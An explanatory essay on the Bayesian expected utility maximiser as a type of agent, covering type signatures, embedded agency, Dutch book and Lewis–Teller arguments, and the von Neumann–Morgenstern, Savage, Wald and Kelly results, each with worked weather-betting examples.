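# The Bayesian expected utility maximiser as a type of agent: its inputs, its outputs, and its place in the world

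## What is an agent's type signature, and what is the Bayesian one?

A Bayesian expected utility maximiser is an agent that assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, revises them by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. It is the standard model of rational choice in decision theory, and economists and artificial intelligence researchers also use it. Philosophers mostly treat it as an account of how one ought to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Classical economists have also used it to describe and predict what people do, but many of those predictions fail, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.

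The model is also used to describe what kind of thing an agent is: what parts it has, what their inputs and outputs are, and how they relate to the brain, circuit or company that makes the choices. The main support for this use comes from coherence theorems, which derive probabilities, utilities or both from conditions such as never accepting a sure loss. These theorems concern an agent that interacts with the world only through bets whose terms are fixed in advance. Animals and robots are limited parts of the world they act on, and they aren't given a list of bets. Whether the model can still describe them depends on exactly what it attributes to an agent.

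### A term from programming

In programming, a function's type signature specifies what kind of data the function accepts and what kind it returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" both take a real number and return a real number, so both have the signature ℝ → ℝ, although their results differ for every input except 1. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an introductory essay, uses this pair to show that a signature describes a function's general structure but not its specific behaviour. This general description is enough for a compiler to reject a program that passes a word to "add 1", without running the program or needing information about its purpose.

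John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents and AI alignment, extended the term to agents in *Selection Theorems* (2021). He divides an agent's type signature into three parts. Representation covers what the agent's high-level components are and which data structure, or mathematical object, can represent each one. Interface covers the inputs and outputs, both among the components and between the agent and its environment. Embedding is how this abstract description relates to the low-level system that implements it, such as a nervous system or a chip.

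An error in any of the three can ruin an agent. *Understanding Selection Theorems* illustrates this with imaginary floor-cleaning robots. One robot prefers a polished floor until it has applied the polish, then prefers the floor without it, so it keeps applying and removing polish. The same robot represents the room as the pixels from its camera, so it behaves as though it had moved when a photograph of another room is held up to the lens. Another robot's decision-making component outputs English sentences where the motors need control signals, so the robot stands beside the mop repeating "pick up mop".

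The essay attributes the polishing loop to a goal that takes the current state of the room as input. Wentworth corrects this in a comment on the essay, saying that a well-behaved robot's goal probably takes the same input but maps each state to a real number, which the robot acts to increase. The looping robot's goal might instead map each state to an action or to a preferred next state. A goal of that kind can lead the robot in a circle, but a robot that increases the number at every step can never return the room to an earlier state. This is a fair first reason to represent goals by numbers, but it is far from proof that every sensible agent must have numerical goals.

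### Probabilities, utilities and the loop

The Bayesian signature needs a handful of definitions. A probability distribution assigns each possibility a number from 0 to 1, with the numbers summing to 1 across possibilities that exclude each other and leave nothing out. On the usual reading the numbers measure an agent's degrees of belief. A utility function assigns a real number to each outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act A is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

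EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The utilities must represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, not only their ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to bring an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Suppose being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry and unencumbered 10. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities change to 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but taking the umbrella now has expected utility 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The choice of zero point and unit doesn't matter, because adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

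Bayes' rule governs the beliefs. If H is a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence, the probability of H after learning E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior. The divisor P(E) is the probability of the evidence, added up over every hypothesis under consideration.

An agent usually acts more than once. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes the resulting loop in the notation of a partially observable Markov decision process. At step t, the world is in a state zₜ, which the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation xₜ that depends on the state, often noisily, and chooses an action aₜ. The world then moves to a new state zₜ₊₁, which depends on the old state, the action and chance. The agent's history h is everything it has observed and done so far. A policy π(a | h) is a rule that gives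 an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history.

The agent's world-model is its set of assumptions about which states produce which observations and how actions change the state. The agent uses these assumptions to update its belief in two stages. Before the next observation, it predicts the probability of each state from its current belief and the assumed effect of its last action. After the observation, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each state's predicted probability by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Finally, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility over whole trajectories of states, observations and actions. The agent can do all this with a wrong world-model. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone with a harmless goal that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map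 mislabels a motorway as its destination.

### The entry for the coherence theorems

Wentworth illustrates the idea of a type signature with the one he attributes to the coherence theorems. He summarises them as showing that any strategy that is not dominated is equivalent to maximising Bayesian expected utility, though it is disputed whether any one theorem proves all of that. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some.

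The representation in this entry consists only of a utility function and a probability distribution, both of which take "bet outcomes" as their input. A bet is an option with a payoff fixed in advance for each possible outcome, and it affects the agent only through that payoff. The environment supplies the list of bets. The agent takes in observations, uses them to update the distribution by Bayes' rule, and outputs actions that maximise expected utility.

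Under the embedding, the agent must interact with its environment only through the specified bets, and the distribution and utility function are related to the agent's actual internal workings only by behavioural equivalence. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever goes on inside them.

For example, suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket for $5 that pays $10 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. An agent gives rain a prior probability of 0.3 and, for now, values money in proportion to its amount. On the prior alone, the ticket is worth $3, so the agent would expect to lose $2 by buying it and declines.

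The agent then looks at a barometer. It believes that the barometer falls with probability 0.8 if rain is coming and with probability 0.2 if not. Rain and a falling barometer together have probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and a dry day with a falling barometer has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the total probability of a fall is 0.38. If the barometer does fall, Bayes' rule gives

P(rain | fall) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

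The ticket is now worth about $6.32. The expected gain is about $1.32 from buying and zero from declining, so the agent buys. If the barometer had not fallen, the posterior would have been 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10, and buying would have had an expected loss of about $4.03.

The best policy, then, is to buy after a fall and decline otherwise. Before anyone looks at the barometer, that policy has a 0.24 chance of winning $5 net and a 0.14 chance of losing $5, for an expected gain of 50 cents. Never buying yields nothing and always buying loses $2 on average, so the reading is worth up to 50 cents to this agent. This value comes from comparing policies, so the agent needs no separate curiosity to want the reading.

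Changing the utility function can change an agent's action even when its probabilities stay the same. Suppose the agent has $8 in total and its utility is the natural logarithm of its wealth, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. After the barometer falls, buying the ticket leaves it with $13 at probability 0.63 or $3 at probability 0.37, for an expected utility of about 2.02. Keeping the $8 has utility 2.08, so this agent declines the ticket. An agent whose utility is proportional to money buys it, and both are correctly maximising their own expected utility.

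The example fits the signature because its description leaves so much out. The ticket is a bet in the required sense because its terms are fixed, buying it does not alter the weather, and the agent has no stake in the rain apart from the $10. The example also shows behavioural equivalence. An index card taped to the barometer with the words "buy after a fall, otherwise decline" produces the same purchases as a computer that multiplies out the probabilities. On this one problem, both count equally as Bayesian expected utility maximisers. An observer who sees only the purchases learns only that the posterior seems to lie above one half after a fall and below it otherwise. To narrow the posterior down further, the observer would have to offer tickets at other prices.

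Wentworth presents the entry as an illustration with known faults. He thinks neither the theorems' assumptions nor the resulting signature has quite the right form for real-world agents.

### Choice as a function of a function

A more compact signature for an agent leaves out the distribution and the utility function and keeps only the step from prediction to action. Write A for the set of actions and O for the set of outcomes. A map A → O assigns an outcome to every action. An agent, on this account, has the form

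(A → O) → A.

It takes such a map and returns an action. In the post *(A → B) → A* (2018), Scott Garrabrant calls this the type of agency, using B where later writers use O. He reads the arrows first as causation, meaning that the action happens because of what it would bring about, as when someone takes an umbrella because umbrellas keep people dry.

"Pick the maximum", or arg max, has this form. It takes a function that scores every action and returns an action with the highest score. In the ticket example, the function before the barometer reading scores "buy" at −2 and "decline" at 0, so arg max returns "decline". The barometer's fall changes the function, which now scores "buy" at 1.32 and "decline" still at 0, so the same operation returns "buy".

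The compact form still relies on the Bayesian steps: the agent observes, updates and weighs outcomes by probability before arg max begins, and the function contains the results. If O is a set of real numbers, the function also contains the utilities. If O contains outcomes such as "wet" and "dry", the preferences must be part of the operation that chooses, and under uncertainty the function has to send each action to a probability distribution over outcomes.

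The form is also permissive. As a commenter under Garrabrant's post points out, an operation that ignores its input and always returns the same action also has the type (A → O) → A. A hopeless agent can therefore have the same signature as a good one. However, any agent of this type must lose information when there are at least two possible outcomes. For example, with two actions and three outcomes, there are nine possible maps from actions to outcomes but only two actions to choose from, so many different predictions must lead to the same choice.

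Game theorists and logicians study operations of this type as selection functions, which Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva introduced. Hedges (2013), in *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals*, derives the type from ordinary maximisation. If a function p gives each choice in a set X a real value, max takes p and returns the best value, so its type is (X → ℝ) → ℝ. Arg max takes p and returns a choice with that value, so its type is (X → ℝ) → X. Hedges then allows any set in place of the real numbers and any selection function in place of arg max, and proves that a version of Nash's theorem on the existence of equilibria still holds for a wide class of the resulting games.

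*A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* (Ghani, 2025) uses a variant that returns the set of all acceptable actions, so it can handle ties. One version accepts every action whose utility is within ε of the best. A Nash equilibrium, in which neither of two players can gain by changing only their own move, can be expressed as two copies of arg max used in parallel, each applied to one player's payoffs with the other player's move held fixed.

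The idea has also returned to programming. *Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)* (Plotkin and Xie, 2025) describes a language in which a program can consult the losses that would follow from each of its options and then choose by a rule the programmer has written. An earlier language by Martín Abadi and Gordon Plotkin had the optimal choice built in. Plotkin and Xie object that this assumes perfect knowledge of every option, which learning algorithms and game-playing programs seldom have.

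This body of work relaxes the Bayesian requirement that an agent maximise, since an agent of the form (A → O) → A can settle for an approximate maximum or maximise nothing at all. It still assumes a complete map from actions to their results, which every selection function takes as its input.

### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) begin *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what goes wrong when an agent is part of its environment, with the question of where that map comes from. They introduce two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, in full detail, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He doesn't need to think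 about himself, because his brain is not in the game.

Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. There is no controller or screen between her and the environment, and the action she will choose is itself a fact about it. Demski and Garrabrant write that "Emmy is the universe poking itself." She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store even one exact hypothesis about all of it. She is made of the same matter as her surroundings, so she can reason about her own workings and change them, and parts of her can work against the rest.

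Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic because these agents stand outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed input and output channels. An embedded agent, like Emmy, is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. The formal example they give of a dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which assigns probabilities to all computable environments and chooses actions with high expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of these environments. Demski and Garrabrant consider AIXI a real achievement that makes Alexei's situation well understood, and they want an equally good theory for Emmy.

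Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, make the same distinction between what they call decoupled and embedded agents. A decoupled Bayesian agent has beliefs about an environment, which may contain other agents but never itself. An embedded one has beliefs about a universe, meaning the environment together with the agent's own policy, so it must also predict its own actions. The distinction matters to them partly because, in a world with several learning agents, the others form expectations about this one, and it cannot model them well without also modelling itself.

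The Bayesian signature is hard to fill in if the buyer of the rain ticket is in Emmy's position. Nobody has given her a list of bets, and the map from her actions to their outcomes would have to describe a world in which she takes only one of those actions. Her probability distribution covers the whole world but has to fit inside a small part of it.

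## How do betting arguments lead to probabilities, utilities and Bayes' rule?

Suppose for now that somebody supplies the list of bets. Several arguments then derive parts of the Bayesian signature from an agent's ticket prices or its preferences among gambles, but most derive only some parts and assume the rest. The arguments that derive probabilities from prices treat money as utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem derives utilities from preferences but assumes that the odds are known. Leonard Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities, but it needs stronger assumptions.

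### Probabilities from ticket prices

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss. In his essay "Truth and Probability", Frank Ramsey remarked in passing that a cunning bettor could make a Dutch book against anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti identified degrees of belief with betting prices and called them coherent if they allow no Dutch book.

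In each of de Finetti's bets, the buyer pays qS for a ticket that returns S if a proposition H is true and nothing if it is false. S is the stake and q is the betting quotient. The argument assumes that an agent with degree of belief q in H regards qS as a fair price, at which it will either buy or sell the ticket.

Suppose an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for $0.40, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain for $0.50. Each price is fair by the agent's own betting quotient, since a ticket with a 0.40 chance of paying $1 has an expected value of $0.40. But if a bookmaker buys one of each, the agent collects $0.90 and then owes $1, because exactly one of the tickets pays, so it loses $0.10 whether or not it rains. If the prices had added up to $1.10, the bookmaker could have sold the agent both tickets and made the same profit. The agent avoids a guaranteed loss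 only if the two prices add up to $1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows, for each axiom of probability, how a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from an agent that violates it. One axiom rules out negative probabilities. An agent that prices a ticket paying a dollar if it rains at minus 10 cents will pay the bookmaker 10 cents to take the ticket, and will also owe a dollar if it rains. Another axiom gives every certain truth probability 1. An agent that prices a dollar ticket on "rain or no rain" at 95 cents will sell it at that price, though it is certain to owe the dollar.

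The remaining axiom is additivity: if two propositions exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose an agent prices a ticket on "only rain" at 30 cents, one on "only snow" at 10 cents and one on "only one of the two" at 50 cents. The bookmaker sells the agent the combined ticket for 50 cents and buys the two separate tickets from it for a total of 40 cents. If the combined ticket wins, so does one of the separate tickets, and the agent owes the bookmaker exactly what it collects. The agent therefore loses 10 cents whatever the weather.

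Checking the axioms one at a time can miss incoherence in an agent that has prices for only a few propositions. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) gives an example, adapted here to the weather. An agent prices rain at 0.40 and rain with wind at 0.70, but has no price for rain without wind. No axiom directly compares its two prices. But a bookmaker can sell it a rain-with-wind ticket for 70 cents and buy a rain ticket from it for 40. The agent is then down 30 cents and cannot recover the money, because whenever its own ticket pays a dollar, it owes a dollar on the other. Coherence therefore requires the agent's prices to match some probability function over all the relevant propositions.

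As the philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out, the threat of a sure loss is a reason to obey the axioms only if obeying them makes it possible to avoid such a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that it does. According to their converse Dutch book theorem, if an agent's betting quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. This is because each bet has an expected value of zero under the agent's own probabilities. Expected values add, so any finite set of these bets also has an expected value of zero, whereas a set that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value.

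### Bayes' rule from a book over time

Coherent prices today don't constrain an agent's prices tomorrow. An agent could price rain at 0.30 today and 0.90 tomorrow, having learned nothing, and be coherent on both days. David Lewis set out an argument connecting the two sets of prices in a handout for a Princeton seminar in 1972, and Paul Teller published the argument the next year. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* records that Teller also credited Lewis with the idea of an agent with a rule for updating, which the argument needs.

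The bookmaker can exploit the agent with the barometer if that agent plans to depart from Bayes' rule. The agent assigns probability 0.38 to a fall, and its price for rain conditional on a fall is about 0.63. Bayes' rule requires it to adopt that price after a fall, but suppose it plans to move only to 0.50. The bookmaker then makes three trades with it, each at a price the agent considers fair at the time.

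Before anyone looks at the barometer, the bookmaker sells the agent a conditional ticket for 63.2 cents. It pays $1 if the barometer falls and it rains, and the bookmaker refunds the price if the barometer does not fall. It is equivalent to two ordinary tickets. One pays $1 if the barometer falls and it rains, which the agent values at 24 cents. The other pays 63.2 cents if the barometer does not fall, which the agent values at 0.62 × 63.2, or 39.2 cents.

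The bookmaker also sells a side bet for 5 cents that pays 13.2 cents if the barometer falls. The price is fair because 0.38 × 13.2 is about 5. If the barometer falls, the bookmaker then buys back the rain ticket at the agent's new price of 50 cents.

| Agent's gain or loss, in cents | Barometer falls | Barometer does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket | −63.2 | 0 (refunded) |
| Resale of the rain ticket | +50.0 | no resale |
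| Side bet | +8.2 | −5.0 |
| Total | −5.0 | −5.0 |

The agent is 5 cents poorer in both columns, and it no longer holds a ticket on the rain, so the weather makes no difference. Without the side bet, which spreads the loss over both cases, it would have lost 13.2 cents after a fall and nothing otherwise. In general, the sure loss on a $1 ticket is the gap between the conditional price and the planned price, multiplied by the probability of the evidence. If the agent planned a price above 0.63, the bookmaker would make the same trades in the opposite direction. In 1987 Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that a bookmaker cannot build such a book against an agent that follows Bayes' rule.

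The bookmaker has to know the agent's plan before the barometer moves in order to set the size of the side bet. The argument therefore supports the rule that an agent should plan to move to its conditional probabilities, but it doesn't count against an agent that drops its prior because it now thinks the prior was biased. For this reason, *Dutch Strategy Theorems* adopts the rule as one about plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent that has a plan but might not carry it out is still at risk in some cases, because the bookmaker can add a bet that pays off if the agent departs from the plan. The bookmaker has no basis for designing bets against an agent that has no plan and no definite probability of changing its prices in any particular way.

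The possible observations must also exclude one another and cover every case, as "falls" and "does not fall" do. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has shown that if the observations overlap, a bookmaker can exploit even an agent that always follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent will learn either E₁ or E₂, and both might be true. Learning either one raises the probability that both are true, so the agent can foresee that its price for a ticket on "both" will rise. The bookmaker buys these tickets from the agent now and sells them back later at the higher price.

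A similar book supports Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, which most philosophers find much harder to accept. The principle requires an agent's present probability for A, on the supposition that it will later give A probability r, to be r. A bookmaker can profit from anyone who violates it. But William Talbott describes a person who had spaghetti last night and is 99 per cent sure of it. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, and expects that in a year she will have forgotten last night's dinner and will give it a probability of 0.1 of having been spaghetti. She plainly shouldn't lower her confidence to 0.1 now. A book over time exposes a mismatch between present and future prices, which in this case comes from forgetting. The Lewis–Teller argument has more force because the agent's later price is part of a plan it has now, for a case in which it learns something and forgets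 nothing.

The book in the table requires the agent to have a price for the barometer's fall. Some agents are disposed to react to evidence that they have no price for, or even no concept of. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* extends the argument to these agents with a geometric proof that treats an agent's present and planned prices as the coordinates of a single point. A Bayesian agent's point lies within a certain convex region. If an agent's point lies outside it, the line from the nearest point of the region to the agent's point gives the stakes of a winning book against the agent.

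The result is a weaker requirement, that some choice of probabilities for the evidence would make the agent's plan Bayesian. An agent that prices rain at 0.30 and plans to move to 0.50 after a fall and 0.10 otherwise meets this requirement, because its plan would be Bayesian if a fall had probability one half. If it plans to move to 0.50 after a fall and 0.35 otherwise, no probability for a fall would make the plan Bayesian, and a bookmaker can buy a rain ticket from the agent now for 30 cents and sell it back later for at least 35. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* covers the separate case of evidence with prior probability zero, for which the usual form of Bayes' rule would divide by zero.

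### How much a bookmaker can take

A loss of 5 cents on a dollar ticket could grow without limit if the bookmaker could raise the stakes at will. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculated the largest sure loss for an agent that must always be able to pay. At every moment its wealth has to cover the most it could owe on all the contracts it has sold, without counting what it might win on others. The answer depends on how far the agent's current prediction is from the average of the predictions it plans to make later, weighted by how likely it thinks each observation is. They measure this distance, D, by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two predictions give to any one event. The largest share of its initial wealth that a bookmaker can be sure of taking is

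D / (1 + D).

The barometer agent currently gives rain a probability of 0.30 and plans to move to 0.50 if the barometer falls. Suppose it plans to move to the correct Bayesian figure, about 0.097, if the barometer doesn't fall. Its average planned prediction is then 0.38 × 0.50 + 0.62 × 0.097, or 0.25, so D is 0.05 and the largest share is 0.05 / 1.05, just under 4.8 per cent.

If the agent starts with $100, it loses $4.76. The bookmaker first sells it about 95 rain tickets at 30 cents each. For each ticket, the bookmaker also pays the agent 25 cents for a promise to hand over, after the barometer reading, whatever the agent then thinks a rain ticket is worth. After the reading, the bookmaker buys the tickets back at that new price. The agent uses all the money from this sale to keep its promises, so it ends up with no tickets and has lost 5 cents on each one. One more ticket would break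 the rule that the agent must be able to pay what it owes. Even when D has its maximum value of 1, the bookmaker can take only half of the agent's wealth.

This measure misses some departures from Bayes' rule. If the agent planned to move to 0.50 after a fall and about 0.18 otherwise, the average would be 0.30 and D would be zero. The agent would still lose 5 cents to the Lewis–Teller book, because that book includes a ticket on rain and a falling barometer together. Reason and colleagues allow bets on the weather and bets on the barometer but none on the combination, since many of the predictive models they study give no separate probability for it.

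Their experiments also bear on how much incoherence matters when there is no bookmaker. They took two formulas for choosing which data to collect next that always agree for a coherent model, and applied them to eight approximate machine-learning models in 1,000 simulated environments. The formulas disagreed on between 26 and 80 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, and never for an exact Bayesian one. The harm from a disagreement depended on how accurate the model was and did not correlate with how incoherent it was, and even a model that updates perfectly can predict badly if it starts from bad assumptions.

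### Utilities from trades and gambles

The bets so far have been in dollars, on the assumption that a dollar gained or lost always matters equally to the agent. Arguments for utilities have to start from the agent's preferences. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) begins with someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person has a mushroom slice and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom for free. This is a dominated strategy, because refusing every swap would have left them with the same slice and one more penny.

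In another example from the same essay, Alice trades different quantities of apples and oranges. She starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. She has lost three apples for nothing, however she values apples relative to oranges. If no consistent set of exchange rates fits an agent's trades, some rearrangement of those trades would have left it with more of one good and no less of any other. If a consistent set does fit, one can express all the rates in a common unit and call it utility.

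An agent also needs a way to choose between gambles, which exchange rates between goods the agent is sure to receive do not provide. Von Neumann and Morgenstern addressed this in the 1940s. They define a lottery as a list of outcomes, each with a known probability, and assume that an agent's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions, which Levine summarises. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity rules out cycles like the one with the pizzas. Continuity rules out sudden reversals of preference when probabilities change slightly. Independence means that if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a mixture of L with any third lottery N to a mixture of M with N in the same proportions. Philosophers dispute some of these conditions, especially completeness.

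If all four hold, there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when

Σ L(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ M(o) · u(o), summed over all outcomes o,

where L(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery L. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

We can derive utilities for the walker with the umbrella from the walker's choices. We give the best outcome, dry without an umbrella, utility 1, and the worst, wet, utility 0. The walker then chooses between being dry with an umbrella for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The walker takes the lottery at p = 1 and the certain outcome at p = 0. By continuity, the walker is indifferent at some p in between, and that p is the utility of being dry with an umbrella. It is one half for the original utilities of 10, 5 and 0, and one third for the altered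 utilities of 8, 4 and 2.

Independence then lets the walker replace any outcome in a lottery with its equivalent mixture of best and worst. This reduces every lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, and the walker prefers the lottery with the larger chance. Going without an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6 gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome. The original walker takes the umbrella because 0.4 is less than one half, while the altered walker leaves it at home because 0.4 is more than one third.

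Levine gives competition as one reason to expect such preferences in practice. An agent with cyclic preferences pays to trade around the cycle and ends up poorer, so over time the agents that remain may look as though they maximise something, even if nobody designed them to. This argument applies most directly to transitivity, because an agent that violates completeness by refusing to compare two lotteries need not pay anything.

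### Where the agent supplies its own probabilities

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to lotteries whose probabilities are already given. A ticket that pays out if it rains isn't such a lottery until someone states the chance of rain, so the theorem cannot explain why an agent should have probabilities at all. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues for the opposite order, first proving that an agent with an undominated strategy must act as if it multiplies utilities by certain quantities, and only then calling those quantities probabilities.

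Savage's theorem of 1954 achieves much of this. Savage describes a choice without using probabilities. He specifies a set of states of the world and a set of consequences, and defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Thoma illustrates this format, which has since become standard, with the decision whether to live on a boat. There are two states: the boat is seaworthy, or it is not. Living on the boat leads to life afloat without storm damage if it is seaworthy, and with storm damage if it is not. Staying in one's home town leads to life as usual in both states.

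Savage assumes that the agent can rank all such acts and that its ranking obeys several further postulates. The best known is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequences in some states, the choice between them doesn't depend on what those shared consequences are. From the whole set he proves that there are a probability function P over states and a utility function u over consequences such that the agent weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when the expected utility of f is at least that of g. For a finite set of states, the expected utility of f would be

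Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

The probabilities come from choices between bets with the same prize. If an agent would rather receive $10 if it rains than $10 if a certain horse wins, it considers rain more probable. Another of Savage's postulates ensures that this ranking stays the same if the prize changes. To turn the ranking into numbers, he compares rain with finely divided events. Ten coin tosses, for example, have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose the agent is indifferent about which sequence carries the prize. If it prefers a bet on rain to a bet on any 307 sequences, but prefers a bet on any 308 to a bet on rain, its probability for rain lies between 0.2998 and 0.3008. Savage's postulates require that such divisions can be as fine as one likes, so his full theorem needs infinitely many states. Once he has the probabilities, he can treat acts as lotteries and derive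 the utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

The sure-thing principle also yields Bayes' rule for plans. To find which of two acts the agent prefers if the barometer falls, we make their outcomes identical in every state where it does not fall and see which act the agent chooses. These choices maximise expected utility under the agent's probabilities conditional on a fall. Like the Lewis–Teller argument, this result concerns what the agent now plans to do after a fall, and the agent may not keep to that plan.

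*An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) considers a statistician who knows how probable each observation is in each possible state of the world, and the loss from each action in each state, but has no probabilities for the states themselves. A decision rule is a policy for this problem, and its risk in a state is its average loss when that state is the true one. A Bayes solution is a rule that minimises the expected risk for some prior over the states. Wald proved that, under some weak conditions, the statistician can replace any rule that is not a Bayes solution with one that is, without increasing the risk in any state.

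The $5 rain ticket that pays $10 has two states, rain and dry, and four simple rules.

| Rule | Average gain if it rains | Average gain if dry | Best when the prior for rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | $0 | $0 | below 0.2 |
| Buy only after a fall | $4 | −$1 | between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Always buy | $5 | −$5 | above 0.8 |
| Buy only if there is no fall | $1 | −$4 | never |

In both states, the last rule does worse than buying after a fall, so no prior makes it best. Each of the other three is best for some range of priors. Tossing a coin to decide between never buying and always buying gives an average of $2.50 if it rains and −$2.50 if it stays dry. Buying after a fall does better than the coin toss in both states, so no prior makes the coin toss best either.

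A geometric argument connects the two facts. Each rule is a point on a graph, with its gain in rain on one axis and its gain in dry weather on the other. Because the agent can also choose between rules at random, the attainable points fill a convex region. An undominated rule lies on the upper right edge of this region, so some straight line through it has the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights are a prior for which the rule is best. The same rule may be best for many different priors, as the range from 0.2 to 0.8 shows.

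| Argument | What it takes as given | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch book at one time | Prices for bets, with money as utility | Prices that obey the laws of probability |
| Lewis–Teller book over time | Current prices and a plan for each possible observation | A plan that follows Bayes' rule |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences among lotteries with known probabilities | A utility function |
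| Savage | Preferences among acts, which are functions from states to consequences | A probability function and a utility function |
| Wald's complete class theorem | A loss function and the probability of each observation in each state | A prior over states, with Bayes' rule applied to it |

The theories differ in which probabilities are given as part of the options. The description of a von Neumann–Morgenstern lottery includes its odds, so two people who disagree about the chance of rain can still agree about every such lottery. The description of one of Savage's acts, such as "gain $5 if it rains and lose $5 if it does not", includes no odds, so the two people have to supply their own and may choose differently. In Wald's problem, both are told how reliable the barometer is, and each supplies only a prior probability of rain.

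Savage's theorem comes closest to yielding the whole signature, but it requires an agent that can rank every function from states to consequences, including many that no one could offer. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker later developed a theory that drops the division into acts, states and consequences.

### Log wealth from long-run growth

None of these theorems determines which utility function an agent should have, so Savage's agent may seek risk or avoid it. In one special setting, competition does determine the utility function. In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs considered a gambler who faces a long series of independent bets and can stake any part of their current wealth on each.

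Suppose each bet has a 0.6 chance of winning at even odds, so that the gambler either gains or loses the amount staked. A gambler who stakes a fraction f of current wealth every time multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Over many bets, the proportion of wins tends to 0.6. With probability 1, therefore, the average growth in the logarithm of wealth per bet approaches

g(f) = 0.6 · ln(1 + f) + 0.4 · ln(1 − f).

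This is the expected change in log wealth from a single bet. To maximise it, set its derivative to zero:

0.6 / (1 + f) = 0.4 / (1 − f), so f = 0.2.

The best stake is 20 per cent of wealth. It gives long-run growth of about 2.0 per cent per bet, so after 100 bets with the typical 60 wins the gambler has about 7.5 times the starting sum. Staking 10 per cent gives growth of about 1.5 per cent. Staking 40 per cent shrinks wealth in the long run by about 0.2 per cent per bet, even though every bet is favourable.

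A gambler who maximises expected wealth does much worse in nearly every case. Each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so the gambler stakes everything on every bet. After ten bets, there is a 0.6 per cent chance of having 1,024 times the starting sum and a 99.4 per cent chance of having nothing. The average is about 6.2 times the starting sum, far more than the 20 per cent stake gives on average, but it comes entirely from the rare case in which the gambler wins all ten bets.

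Kelly's result predicts who will end up with the money, but it gives no reason to value the logarithm of wealth. If gamblers with many different rules start out equal and keep playing, those who act as if their utility were log wealth will almost certainly come to hold nearly all the money. Gamblers also lose money by misjudging probabilities. A gambler with log utility who wrongly believes the chance of winning is 0.7 stakes 40 per cent of their wealth on each bet, and so slowly loses money even though the bets are favourable.

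The agent with $8 and logarithmic utility that refused the $5 rain ticket was following Kelly's rule. For a 0.63 chance at even odds, the best stake is about 26 per cent of wealth, or $2.11, and the ticket cost more than twice that. If the bookmaker had sold fractions of a ticket, the agent would have bought about two fifths of one.

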